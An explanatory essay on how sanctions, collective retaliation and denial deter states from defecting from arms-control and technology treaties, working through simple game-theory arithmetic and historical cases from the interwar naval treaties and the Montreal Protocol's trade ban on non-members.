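# Coalition treaties on dangerous technologies: how sanctions and collective retaliation deter defection

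## Why states break agreements, and what a penalty has to do

Under some treaties, states agree to give up a technology that each could still use to its own advantage. The main naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships. Most states have since renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 2025, several groups have drafted treaties to halt or limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. There is no world police force to enforce any of these agreements. Game theorists call it defection when a state breaks an agreement, openly or in secret, while the others keep it. A defector has to fear the other parties' response, which could be to cut off trade, freeze assets, withhold hardware, rearm or attack.

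Whether the prospect of a penalty deters a state from cheating depends on how much it could gain, how soon the others would notice, which of them would have to act, what they would lose by acting, and whether a state that complied could count on peace. Most of the theory behind these points comes from two Cold War literatures, on game theory and on threats, and much of it can be expressed in a few lines of arithmetic.

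### Two rivals and one weapon

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each build a new weapon or refrain. In this example, a state that builds alone gets a payoff of T = 5 (T for temptation), and a state that refrains while the other builds gets S = 0. If both refrain, each gets C = 3, and if both build, each gets P = 1. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
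| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 5 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both build and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both refrained. Any game in which T > C > P > S is called a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces it to a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes arms races in the same terms: each state has reason to arm whatever the others do, all would gain from mutual restraint, and no authority above them can enforce a bargain.

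The problem changes if building the weapon alone brings only 2, because the weapon endangers its owner almost as much as its target. A state that expects its rival to refrain now does best by refraining (3 against 2), and a state that expects its rival to build still does best by building (1 against 0). In this trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each state builds only because it fears the other will. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, refraining brings A 3p on average and building brings 2p + (1 − p), so A refrains when p is at least 0.5. A needs more confidence when misplaced trust would do more harm. If S, the payoff for refraining alone, were −8 because that state would lose a war, A would have to be at least 90 percent sure that B would refrain.

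In a trust dilemma, a state mainly needs evidence about its rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evidence of the rival's restraint would not stop a state from building, because building benefits it most when the rival holds back. Only a penalty or a reward can change that incentive. Governments seldom know which game they are in, because that depends on how the other side values the outcomes.

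In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that payoffs favour restraint when a state would gain little by exploiting the other side, lose little by being exploited, benefit greatly from mutual restraint and otherwise face a painful arms race. Cooperation also depends on what each side expects the other to do and on technology. It is easier when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* disputes the starting point of this analysis, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of international conflict and that the general problem of enforcing agreements under anarchy needs better ones. The criticism is fair when applied to a simple payoff table, which leaves out inspectors, third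 parties and the chance to reconsider.

### When the only penalty is the end of the treaty

Treaties last for years, and this gives each party something to hold over the other. Suppose A and B face the same choice every year, and each announces that it will refrain until the other builds and then build for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Permanent restraint is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T in the first year and P in every later one, worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in all. Restraint is at least as good when

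δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A government must value next year at least half as much as this year, and one that expects to lose office or fight a war within months may not. The fraction reflects most of Jervis's conditions, since it shrinks as T falls, as C rises and as P gets worse. It does not include S, so the condition measures temptation but not fear, and a state can satisfy it easily and still build the weapon out of fear.

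The calculation assumes that B notices at once. If B needs k years to find out, A collects 5 each year until then, and the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. δ must then be at least about 0.71 for a two-year lag and about 0.87 for a five-year lag. For this reason, Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counted both "the shadow of the future" and the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the things that make reciprocity work.

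A threat is credible if the punisher would find it worthwhile to carry it out once the violation has happened. B's threat is credible in a narrow sense, since against a rival that builds every year, building brings a payoff of 1 and refraining brings 0. But a year or two later, each state is earning 1 and could earn 3 if they dropped the quarrel and signed the treaty again. Game theorists call this renegotiation. A violator that expects it will discount the threat heavily, because it can keep its gain of 2, endure a short period of bad relations and then negotiate a return to the treaty.

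One fix is to make the punishment benefit the state that imposes it. Suppose a violator must refrain for one year while its victim builds, after which both return to the treaty. The victim earns 5 that year, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The violator gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 a year later, so the rule deters cheating if 3δ ≥ 2. This requires a discount factor of at least about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the cruder threat. In practice, reparations or dismantling facilities under inspection would be rough equivalents. The violator will accept the punishment only while membership is worth more to it than being outside the treaty.

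### A single gamble

A secret weapons programme is often closer to one bet than to a yearly choice. The state builds, and either it gets caught or it does not. Let q be the probability that the others detect the violation, and F the loss they then inflict. Cheating brings T − qF on average and compliance brings C, so compliance is the better choice when

qF ≥ T − C.

The gain from cheating in the example is 2. If the probability of detection, q, is 0.4, the penalty, F, must be at least 5. If better inspection raised q to 0.8, the required penalty would fall to 2.5. Detection and punishment can substitute for each other over a wide range, but if F is zero, no amount of inspection will deter cheating.

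Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point when negotiators were arguing mostly about how to detect nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He examined the possible consequences the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget, and thought that economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain and would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also foresaw that the injured state might be tempted to forgive, because its long-term policies might look more promising than "countering an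 accomplished evasion".

Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured party back where it would have been without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if there had never been a treaty. He thought restoration a weak deterrent, because the cheat's position amounts to "heads you lose, tails we're even". The example payoffs support this view. Restoration takes a violator that has been caught from 5 down to 1, a loss of 4, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, less than the 2 needed to deter. Restoration would deter only if q were at least 0.5. For a state that thinks the treaty hardly better than an arms race, with C at 1.5, q would have to be at least 0.875. Such a state has little to fear from the treaty's collapse, so deterring it requires a threat of something worse. Iklé argued that to make that threat, the injured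 parties must show that they will accept both heavier military spending and the risk of a fiercer arms competition.

### Nine punishers and one holdout

Most treaties on dangerous technologies have many members, and a coalition can inflict larger losses than any single rival could, but its members have to agree to do so. Suppose ten states belong to the treaty and one of them considers cheating. Each of the other nine can cut its trade with the violator, in which case the violator loses 0.6 and the punisher loses 0.3. If all nine do so, the violator loses 5.4, which is above the threshold of 5, so it is worse off for cheating. If there is even one holdout, a state that declines to take part, the violator loses at most 4.8 and is better off cheating.

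Once the violation has come to light, each of the nine has a reason not to punish it. Its share of the punishment costs 0.3, the violation has already happened, and the penalty would hurt the violator just as much if others bore the cost. A member that keeps the treaty but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider, as distinct from a first-order free rider, which breaks the treaty. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good*, a law article on environmental agreements, is named for this problem, since all members enjoy the benefits of enforcement whether or not they contributed.

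A member has a stronger reason to help punish a violation if it is pivotal, meaning that the penalty would fall short without it. Suppose an unpunished violation ends the treaty, so that every member drops from 3 a year to 1. A member that is sure it is pivotal then gives up 0.3 to save 2 a year. In the example all nine members are pivotal, but this reasoning holds only if each trusts the other eight to take part. A state that expects even one holdout expects the penalty to fail anyway, so it may as well keep its 0.3. Having spare members does not solve the problem. If there are twelve possible punishers and any nine are enough, the penalty still works with three holdouts, but no member is indispensable and each can hope to be one of the three. Negotiators sometimes make states pivotal on purpose, through a minimum participation clause that delays a treaty's entry into force until enough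 of them have joined.

Real states also differ in weight. Suppose one large economy accounts for 3.0 of the 5.4 and eight small ones for 0.3 each. The coalition can lose one small member (5.1 remains) but not the large one, so a violator has good reason to court the large state. The problem is worse if the large state is the violator, because the rest can muster only 2.4.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, model that case, treating US pressure on Denmark over Greenland as the violation and the remaining NATO allies as the possible enforcers. The enforcers share the burden of acting, so each one's share shrinks as more join, and an ally that stays silent loses more reputation as more of the others speak up. Joining therefore becomes more attractive as more allies join. The model has two stable outcomes, general enforcement and general silence, separated by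 a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before a given ally gains by following. The threshold is a useful idea, but the model is weak evidence about what real allies would do, because Adl and Williams set the payoffs by judgement and tested it on language models playing the governments.

Coalition members could also penalize states that fail to punish a violator. In the nine-member example, each state that punishes the violator might also reduce its dealings with every holdout, which would lose 0.05 per punisher. If the other eight members act, a holdout loses 0.4 and would do better to punish and lose 0.3. If only five act, it loses 0.25 and stays out. A fairly light secondary penalty can therefore hold the whole coalition together once seven or more members have acted, but it can't get the punishment started. Someone must also impose the secondary penalty, which creates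 another free-rider problem, though each state loses less by doing its part.

A violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, whereas the arithmetic assumes that all nine care equally. Roberts identified this weakness in 2001, observing that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states had shown as little interest in Iraq's compliance. Such regimes depend on a few especially interested states to persuade the rest to act. Reluctant members can also question the evidence, which gives them a respectable reason not to act. Many US allies had come to distrust American intelligence on violations, sometimes for good reason, but Roberts noted that they must also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punitive measures. For deterrence,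 then, q is the chance that the coalition both detects a violation and convinces its least willing pivotal member.

A patient violator can make that harder by cheating in small steps. The economist Thomas Schelling described these "salami tactics" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. The state starts with a breach too small to provoke a reaction, calls it an accident if anyone objects, and goes a little further if nobody does. Five steps worth 0.4 each add up to the full gain of 2, and at every step the nine members would have to spend 2.7 between them to answer a minor breach. Schelling thought a reputation for occasional overreaction might help, because a cheat is less tempted by loopholes if some of them turn out to be traps.

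### When cheating wins the contest

All of these threats rely on a violator that is still exposed to punishment afterwards. For some technologies this may be false. A state that gets far enough ahead might disarm its rivals, or grow too strong for their sanctions to matter. To see the effect, return to the yearly game and let w be the probability that a violation wins outright, in which case the violator collects 5 every year from then on. With probability 1 − w the rivals respond in time and everyone drops to 1. The condition for restraint becomes

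δ(1 − w) ≥ (T − C)/(T − P).

With the usual numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the threat of a renewed arms race deters only while w is below about 0.44, and once w passes 0.5 no amount of patience is enough. Schelling made the same point. A defender whose threat was not believed has "no second chance" to prove it was serious if the act happens once and for all, but can still do so after the other side has begun if the act takes time.

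The penalty must hurt the violator before it gains its advantage. During the breakout, the dash from compliance to the forbidden capability, the other states must notice the violation, agree on a penalty, and leave enough time for it to hurt. If a breakout takes twelve months, inspectors need four to find it, and the coalition needs six more to agree, then a trade embargo that takes a year to hurt comes ten months too late. Economic pressure is slow by nature, which is a serious defect against a fast breakout. Schelling observed that a blockade "does little the first day and not much more the second", though he counted this as a virtue because it gives neither side a reason to shoot.

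*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of a race between two blocs to develop AI, in which the winner gains lasting dominance. Once one bloc detects the other's defection, it can abandon the agreement at once, so the defector improves its chance of winning but also brings back the dangers of an all-out race. How much this deters defection depends on the size of the defector's head start. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the response window, the time in which responding to a secret advance still helps, and finds that growing stocks of computing power shorten it even during a pause that both sides observe.

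A coalition that fails to deter a state in time must make it stop or undo what it has started, which Schelling called compellence. This is harder than deterrence, because a coalition that wants to deter can make its threat and wait for the other side to act, while one that wants to compel must act first, set a deadline, and usually keep punishing the target until it gives way. The cost of 0.3 per member then recurs for as long as the target holds out, so the coalition needs a measure that every pivotal member can sustain for longer than the target can endure it.

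### Making the attempt fail

The other way to deter a state from cheating is to lower its chance of success. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) uses the political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1961 distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens an aggressor with harm far greater than its possible gain, and deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the attack fail. In arms control, denial mostly means withholding the materials or hardware that the technology requires.

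In the single gamble, let s be the probability that a state which tries to build the weapon succeeds, and suppose failure leaves it no worse off. The expected gain from cheating then drops from 2 to 2s. If export controls cut s from 1 to 0.5, the gain is 1 and the penalty needed at q = 0.4 is 2.5. Five punishing members are then enough instead of nine, so the coalition can still deter cheating if four members don't punish.

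Denial also has practical advantages. Suppliers refuse a sale in advance, so nobody needs to prove a violation or keep a coalition angry for years, and denial works even on a government that cares little about its people's losses. It also delays the target, which gives slow penalties time to work. But honest buyers suffer along with dishonest ones, and the target may learn to make the goods itself. The holdout problem also returns among suppliers, where a single one that keeps selling can do more damage than a single state that keeps trading with a violator.

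### The other half of a threat

A penalty deters only if compliance avoids it. "Any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances", Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener believes he won't be shot if he stops. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that the victim may also have to know what the threatener does not want, as well as what it wants.

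The formula for the single gamble can take this in. Let r be the probability that the coalition punishes a state even though it has complied. Compliance is then worth C − rF, and the condition for deterrence becomes

(q − r)F ≥ T − C.

With q at 0.4 and r at 0.2, the necessary penalty doubles from 5 to 10, far more than the nine members can inflict. If r is as high as q, no penalty deters, however harsh. False alarms by inspectors raise r, and so do governments that want the target ruined whether or not it complies.

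American threats often fail, perhaps in large part because targets doubt that complying will spare them punishment. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, collects several counts of how often these threats have succeeded, which range from 18 to 31 percent, and cites a figure of 36 percent for stronger states that tried to compel weaker ones. (Such counts leave out states that behaved because they expected a threat, so they understate the effect of possible punishment.) If strength and resolve were all that mattered, the United States ought to do far better. Pauly blames what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less so. He gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. It often faces several demands at once, and can still be punished over the others after yielding on one. It often faces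 several coercers, and satisfying one does not stop the rest from punishing it. And a confession may reveal things the coercer did not know and lead to new demands.

The second reason matters most for a coalition. If nine members can each impose a penalty, each can also refuse to lift it, and one of them may have an old quarrel with the target unrelated to the treaty. The broader and more determined the group of punishers, the harder it is for anyone to promise that the punishment will end. Pauly suggests attaching a separate penalty to each demand, showing control over allies who might spoil a deal, and telling the target what the punisher already knows, so that the target loses nothing by admitting it. Openness is still risky for the target, because inspections that reassure its rivals could also show them where to strike.

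Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested for the same tension in an experiment. They presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical dispute with China, varying China's relative power and its record of restraint after earlier disputes. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made its assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. They were members of the public with nothing at stake, and a cabinet under real pressure might reason differently, but the pattern fits Schelling's argument. He thought assurance was fairly easy in deterrence, because each day that passes without punishment confirms it. A state already under sanctions lacks that evidence and can judge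 only by the coercer's word and past conduct.

### From lost privileges to force

The mildest penalty a treaty body can impose is to suspend a violator's privileges, such as its vote or its technical assistance. This does almost no harm to the other members, which makes the threat believable but usually too weak. Members can next restrict trade in the controlled goods and refuse to supply hardware. After that, they can freeze the assets of particular companies and officials or bar them from travel, then shut whole sectors such as banking or oil out of their markets, up to a general embargo. Support for broad embargoes erodes because they hurt the punishing states' own exporters and, most of all, civilians in the target country.

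The military steps begin with Iklé's measures, in which the other parties suspend their own restraint and rearm, and continue through naval blockade, sabotage, air strikes and invasion. F grows with each step, but so do the cost and danger to whoever carries out the threat, so the most severe penalty may be the one a violator finds hardest to believe. The lower steps are easier to believe but milder, so coalitions usually start with a modest penalty that all members will accept and threaten harsher ones later.

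States and regional bodies such as the European Union can impose sanctions, but they cannot oblige outsiders to join in. Only the UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on all UN members, under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and Article 42 allows it to authorise force if sanctions fail. By the time Roberts wrote, the Council's members had become the last resort for violations of the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. A binding resolution would greatly help the nine punishers in the example, because it would legally oblige every UN member to join them, including states that never cared about the treaty, and any state that refused would itself commit a violation.

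The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes the resolution. The five therefore have no need to fear binding sanctions, and neither does any state that one of them chooses to protect. The UN imposed sanctions only twice in its first 45 years, on Rhodesia in 1966 and on South Africa in 1977. In the 1990s, after the Cold War, the Council voted for them twelve times. The veto can also weaken a target's assurance that complying will end the sanctions. Unless the original resolution sets an end date, the Council must pass a new one to lift them, and any permanent member can block it, however well the target has behaved.

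## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: rearmament as the only penalty

Five naval powers tried Iklé's restorative penalty long before he described it. On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers on which naval power then rested. They appointed no inspectors and agreed on no sanctions. A government that broke the treaty risked only that the others would start building again too.

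The Washington Naval Treaty, printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships and set a separate cap for aircraft carriers.

| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
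| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five powers could start no new capital ships for ten years, and after that they could only replace ships that had served for twenty years. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, had opened the conference by offering to scrap 15 old American ships and 15 more under construction, 846,000 tons in all. The Americans eventually gave up 771,000 tons, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). In 1924 the US Navy sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target, three years after launching it. Scrapping made any later breakout slower, because a government that changed its mind had to build new ships from scratch.

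The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or strengthen old ones on most of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, and Hong Kong but not Singapore. An American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight Japan would have had no first-class dockyard when it arrived, so Japan was safer than one would expect with three-fifths of the American tonnage. In Jervis's terms, Japan stood to lose less if the Americans cheated.

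Each power had to tell the others the size and starting date of every replacement ship, but nobody checked the figures. Any of the five could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936.

### Why the limits on battleships held

A country that cheated would have gained little from one forbidden battleship. An extra 35,000 tons would have raised Japan from 60 to about 67 percent of the American total, and parity would have taken six such ships. The treaty let a navy start on a replacement three years before the old ship was due to retire, which suggests that construction took about that long. It also required a very large slipway, which a government could fence off but not conceal. The other powers would therefore have had years to notice a battleship programme and respond with their own.

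The threat also worked because Japan and Britain expected to lose an arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow 2022) quotes the advice that Japan's naval leaders sent to their minister, Katō Tomosaburō, during the conference. They wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage (one and a half battleships more than the 60 percent on offer) but told him to give way if he had to, because Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers. Katō thought the ratio would help Japan by keeping two much richer powers "tied down". British leaders also concluded that they could not afford to match American shipbuilding. In the payoff table, P, the result if everyone built, was so poor for both governments that the prospect of it was a real penalty.

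Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, thinks the treaty mostly formalised decisions that governments had already made. Since 1919 Britain had planned its budgets on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years, the US Congress wanted to save money, and Katō had already decided that Japan could not afford the fleet it had planned. If so, few governments were tempted to cheat in the 1920s, and the threat of renewed building had little to deter. But the Americans destroyed ships that were already afloat, and Japan accepted a ratio that enraged many of its officers, so the treaty must have done more than record existing budgets. The five powers extended the pause in the London treaty of 1930 (reproduced by the reference site NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), agreeing to lay down no replacement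 battleships before 1937.

### Cruisers, and Japan's way out

The Washington Treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not in number, so the competition moved to cruisers. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in designing heavy cruisers and meant them as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit cruisers. Britain, the United States and Japan capped them in 1930, but Japan then cheated on the tonnage. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) calls Japan's *Mogami* class probably the worst offender. Other governments found it hard to object without solid proof, which none of them had. The historian Matthew Wright, writing for the website Navy General Board, explains that each power had to declare what it was building, so accusing a state of cheating implied that it had broken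 international law.

Japan could lawfully leave the treaty, so it did not need to cheat on battleships. On 29 December 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered formal notice of withdrawal. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he rejected the ratio system and denied that Japan intended "naval aggrandisement". Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied the same day in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Withdrawal had the same consequence as cheating, the end of the limits, and Japan's government now preferred that to compliance. Japan's values in the payoff table had changed since 1922 because the officers who had hated the ratio from the start had prevailed over those who, like Katō, thought it a bargain.

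Japan's two years' notice gave the other powers no head start in laying down battleships, because they had promised in 1930 not to lay any down until the end of 1936, when Japan would also be free to build. They could draw up designs and order guns in the meantime, but Britain did not approve a schedule for ten new battleships until January 1936.

### Stresa and the separate deal with Germany

During those two years, another set of arms limits collapsed in Europe. The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited it to an army of 100,000 men and a small navy without submarines, and banned it from having an air force. For some years the victors could enforce these terms, with inspectors in Germany until 1927 and troops in the Rhineland until 1930. Both had gone by March 1935, when Hitler's government publicly announced that it had an air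 force and would bring back conscription, so detection was no longer an issue.

On 14 April 1935, the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa, Italy, and condemned German rearmament. They agreed to resist any further attempt to change the Treaty of Versailles but named no penalty. On 18 June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 percent of the Royal Navy's tonnage.

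British ministers expected Germany to build ships anyway and preferred a generous limit to one that nobody would enforce. That was reasonable for Britain, but France shared a land border with Germany and had most to fear from the German army and air force, which the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 did not limit. The agreement also weakened France's position at sea, because it allowed Germany 35 percent of Britain's capital ship tonnage, or 183,750 tons, more than the 175,000 tons France had under the Washington Treaty.

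In the example of the nine punishers, a holdout only avoids its share of the burden of punishing. Britain also received a concession from Germany for standing aside. In return, Britain approved part of the violation, which made it hard for France and Italy to keep treating German warships as illegal. A violator can make such an offer whenever the punishers care about different parts of a treaty, and it can concede least to the state whose particular worry is easiest to settle. Hitler gave up very little, because the German fleet was still far below the 35 percent limit when he cancelled the agreement in April 1939.

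Italy left the coalition next. Mussolini invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and Britain and France supported League of Nations sanctions against Italy. They were now punishing a state whose help they needed to punish Germany. Italy also refused to sign the next naval treaty while it was under sanctions.

### The escalator clause

Only Britain, France and the United States signed the London treaty of March 1936, since Japan had walked out of the conference. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, no longer limited the size of whole fleets, but it kept the 35,000-ton limit for each capital ship and reduced the largest permitted gun to 14 inches. Its escalator clauses, as they became known, allowed the parties to raise the limits if a state outside the treaty exceeded them.

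Under the clause on guns, the 14-inch limit would automatically revert to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. A State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, describes a British plan to tell Tokyo that it would be the only naval power opposed to 14 inches. Japan still refused. Britain gained nothing from the higher limit because it had to order the guns for its 1937 battleships by late 1936, before it knew Japan's answer. Wright recounts that Britain therefore built three more ships with 14-inch guns, while the Americans, on a different schedule, were able to switch their new *North Carolina* class to 16 inches.

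To invoke Article 25, the clause on tonnage, a party needed evidence that an outside power had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits. Any party could then announce that it meant to exceed them too and, after three months of consultation, go ahead even if the others disagreed. But Japan was keeping its plans secret. In December 1936 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that foreign naval attachés thought battleships of 50,000 tons possible, and that his British colleague had information about tests of 18-inch guns. Japan's navy minister said that publishing its plans would endanger national defence. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman base their theory of why arms control is rare on this conflict between openness and security.

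Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States told Tokyo that they would resume their freedom to build unless it could show that reports of oversized ships were false. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that the reports had been "persistent and cumulative" (Hansard, 1938). A week later, Japan declined to give any assurances.

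American officials then disagreed about whether they had grounds to act. According to the *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*, the US Navy wanted to use Article 25. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought they could not certify that Japan had actually built or ordered such a ship. He preferred Article 26, which covered any change of circumstances but allowed a party to alter only its current year's programme. Hull took a middle position. In a telegram of 8 March, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, he admitted that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of a forbidden ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. This was a sensible way to deal with the lack of proof, because a state could otherwise delay retaliation for as long as it kept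 its programme secret.

The three governments agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, about eighteen months after Grew's report. London and Washington believed the new Japanese ships would be at least 43,000 tons, Wright notes, but the *Yamato* came to more than 60,000 and did carry 18-inch guns. Japan could not hide that it was building a battleship, but it did conceal almost 20,000 tons of the ship's displacement. The higher limit suited the Americans better than the British, who had wanted about 40,000 tons because their home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide.

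### Is reciprocal building enough?

Suppose a battleship takes four years to build, the other powers need a year to discover a forbidden one, and they spend six months agreeing on a response. If their yards work no faster than the violator's, their own ship enters service eighteen months after the forbidden one. The building time doesn't change this gap, because it delays both ships equally. A long building time helps the punishers only by giving them a chance to discover the forbidden ship before it is ready and to use any advantage they have in the speed or number of their yards.

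The actual gap was similar. Japan commissioned the *Yamato* in December 1941, and the first American battleship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, followed fourteen months later. Britain ordered two ships of about 40,500 tons in February 1939 and never finished either. Even the *Prince of Wales*, a battleship of the 1936 programme built within the old limits, had been in commission less than nine months when it reached Singapore in December 1941. A lead of a year or so in one or two large battleships could not decide a war, so w, the chance that a violation wins outright, was small and the delay was tolerable.

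A country that retaliates by building warships also needs its own legislature to fund them, and for most of this period neither Congress nor Parliament was ready to do so. Costlow writes that Congress hesitated to pay for warships that the next treaty might oblige it to scrap, and that hopes of further cuts kept the British Admiralty from asking for more carriers and aircraft. The United States did not always build even the ships it was allowed, and one historian Costlow quotes found that American building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938. The treaties' popularity weakened the only penalty for breaking them, because voters who had welcomed the end of one naval race did not want to pay for another. American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's at any time, but Japan's planners had good reason to doubt that Congress would soon fund the ships.

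When the Americans did begin to rearm in earnest, they gave Japan a reason to attack soon. Costlow quotes a Japanese government paper of September 1941, which warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn and that Japan would eventually have to surrender without a fight. Japan attacked three months later. Costlow blames the treaties for Japan's temporary advantage, though they had lapsed years earlier, and the war in China and the American oil embargo of 1941 also pushed Japan towards war. But the Japanese paper does show a danger in answering a violation slowly and openly, because the violator can see when its lead will end and may decide to fight before then.

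## The Montreal Protocol: a ban on trade with outsiders

When Japan left the naval treaties, it lost only the limits on its rivals' fleets. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made it expensive to stay outside. Their main penalty was a ban on trade with countries that did not join.

The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from most ultraviolet radiation. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) points out that the damage is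 the same wherever the gas escapes. Every country therefore benefits when another cuts back. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) counted ozone protection among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

A country that stayed out of the protocol could avoid the cost of converting its factories and sell CFCs, and goods made with them, to countries that had cut production. Economists call this shift of production to outsiders leakage.

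The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze those of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Members later agreed to phase out the CFCs completely, by the end of 1995 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by closing its own factories and importing the chemicals instead.

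### What Article 4 forbids

The 1987 text, which the UN Environment Programme reproduces as *Article 4*, imposed the penalty in stages. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, every member had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing-country members could not export to non-members either. Rich members still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption, so each ton sold to an outsider used up a ton of their domestic allowance. According to the OECD, this rule was meant to make exporters persuade their customers to join. A later amendment banned all members from exporting to non-members, starting in 1993.

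The next stage covered goods that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members had three years to draw up a list and another year to ban imports of the listed goods from non-members, though a member that formally objected to the list was exempt. They then had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board how it was cleaned. Five years into the treaty, the members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible.

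Members also promised to discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and to stop subsidising or insuring exports that would help outsiders produce CFCs. This was a mild way of denying them the technology, and it exempted equipment for recycling CFCs or making substitutes.

A country outside the treaty could escape the trade ban without joining. Members could keep trading with it if a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the limits and it had submitted data showing this. The penalty therefore depended on conduct, and every target knew how to end it. Members could easily meet Schelling's condition that a threat needs a matching assurance, because none of them had any other reason to want to ruin an outsider's refrigerator trade.

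Members have extended the ban each time they added chemicals to the treaty. Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 4*, a member that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. Amendments bind only the states that ratify them, so without this rule an existing member could have refused new amendments without facing the trade ban.

### From 24 countries to all of them

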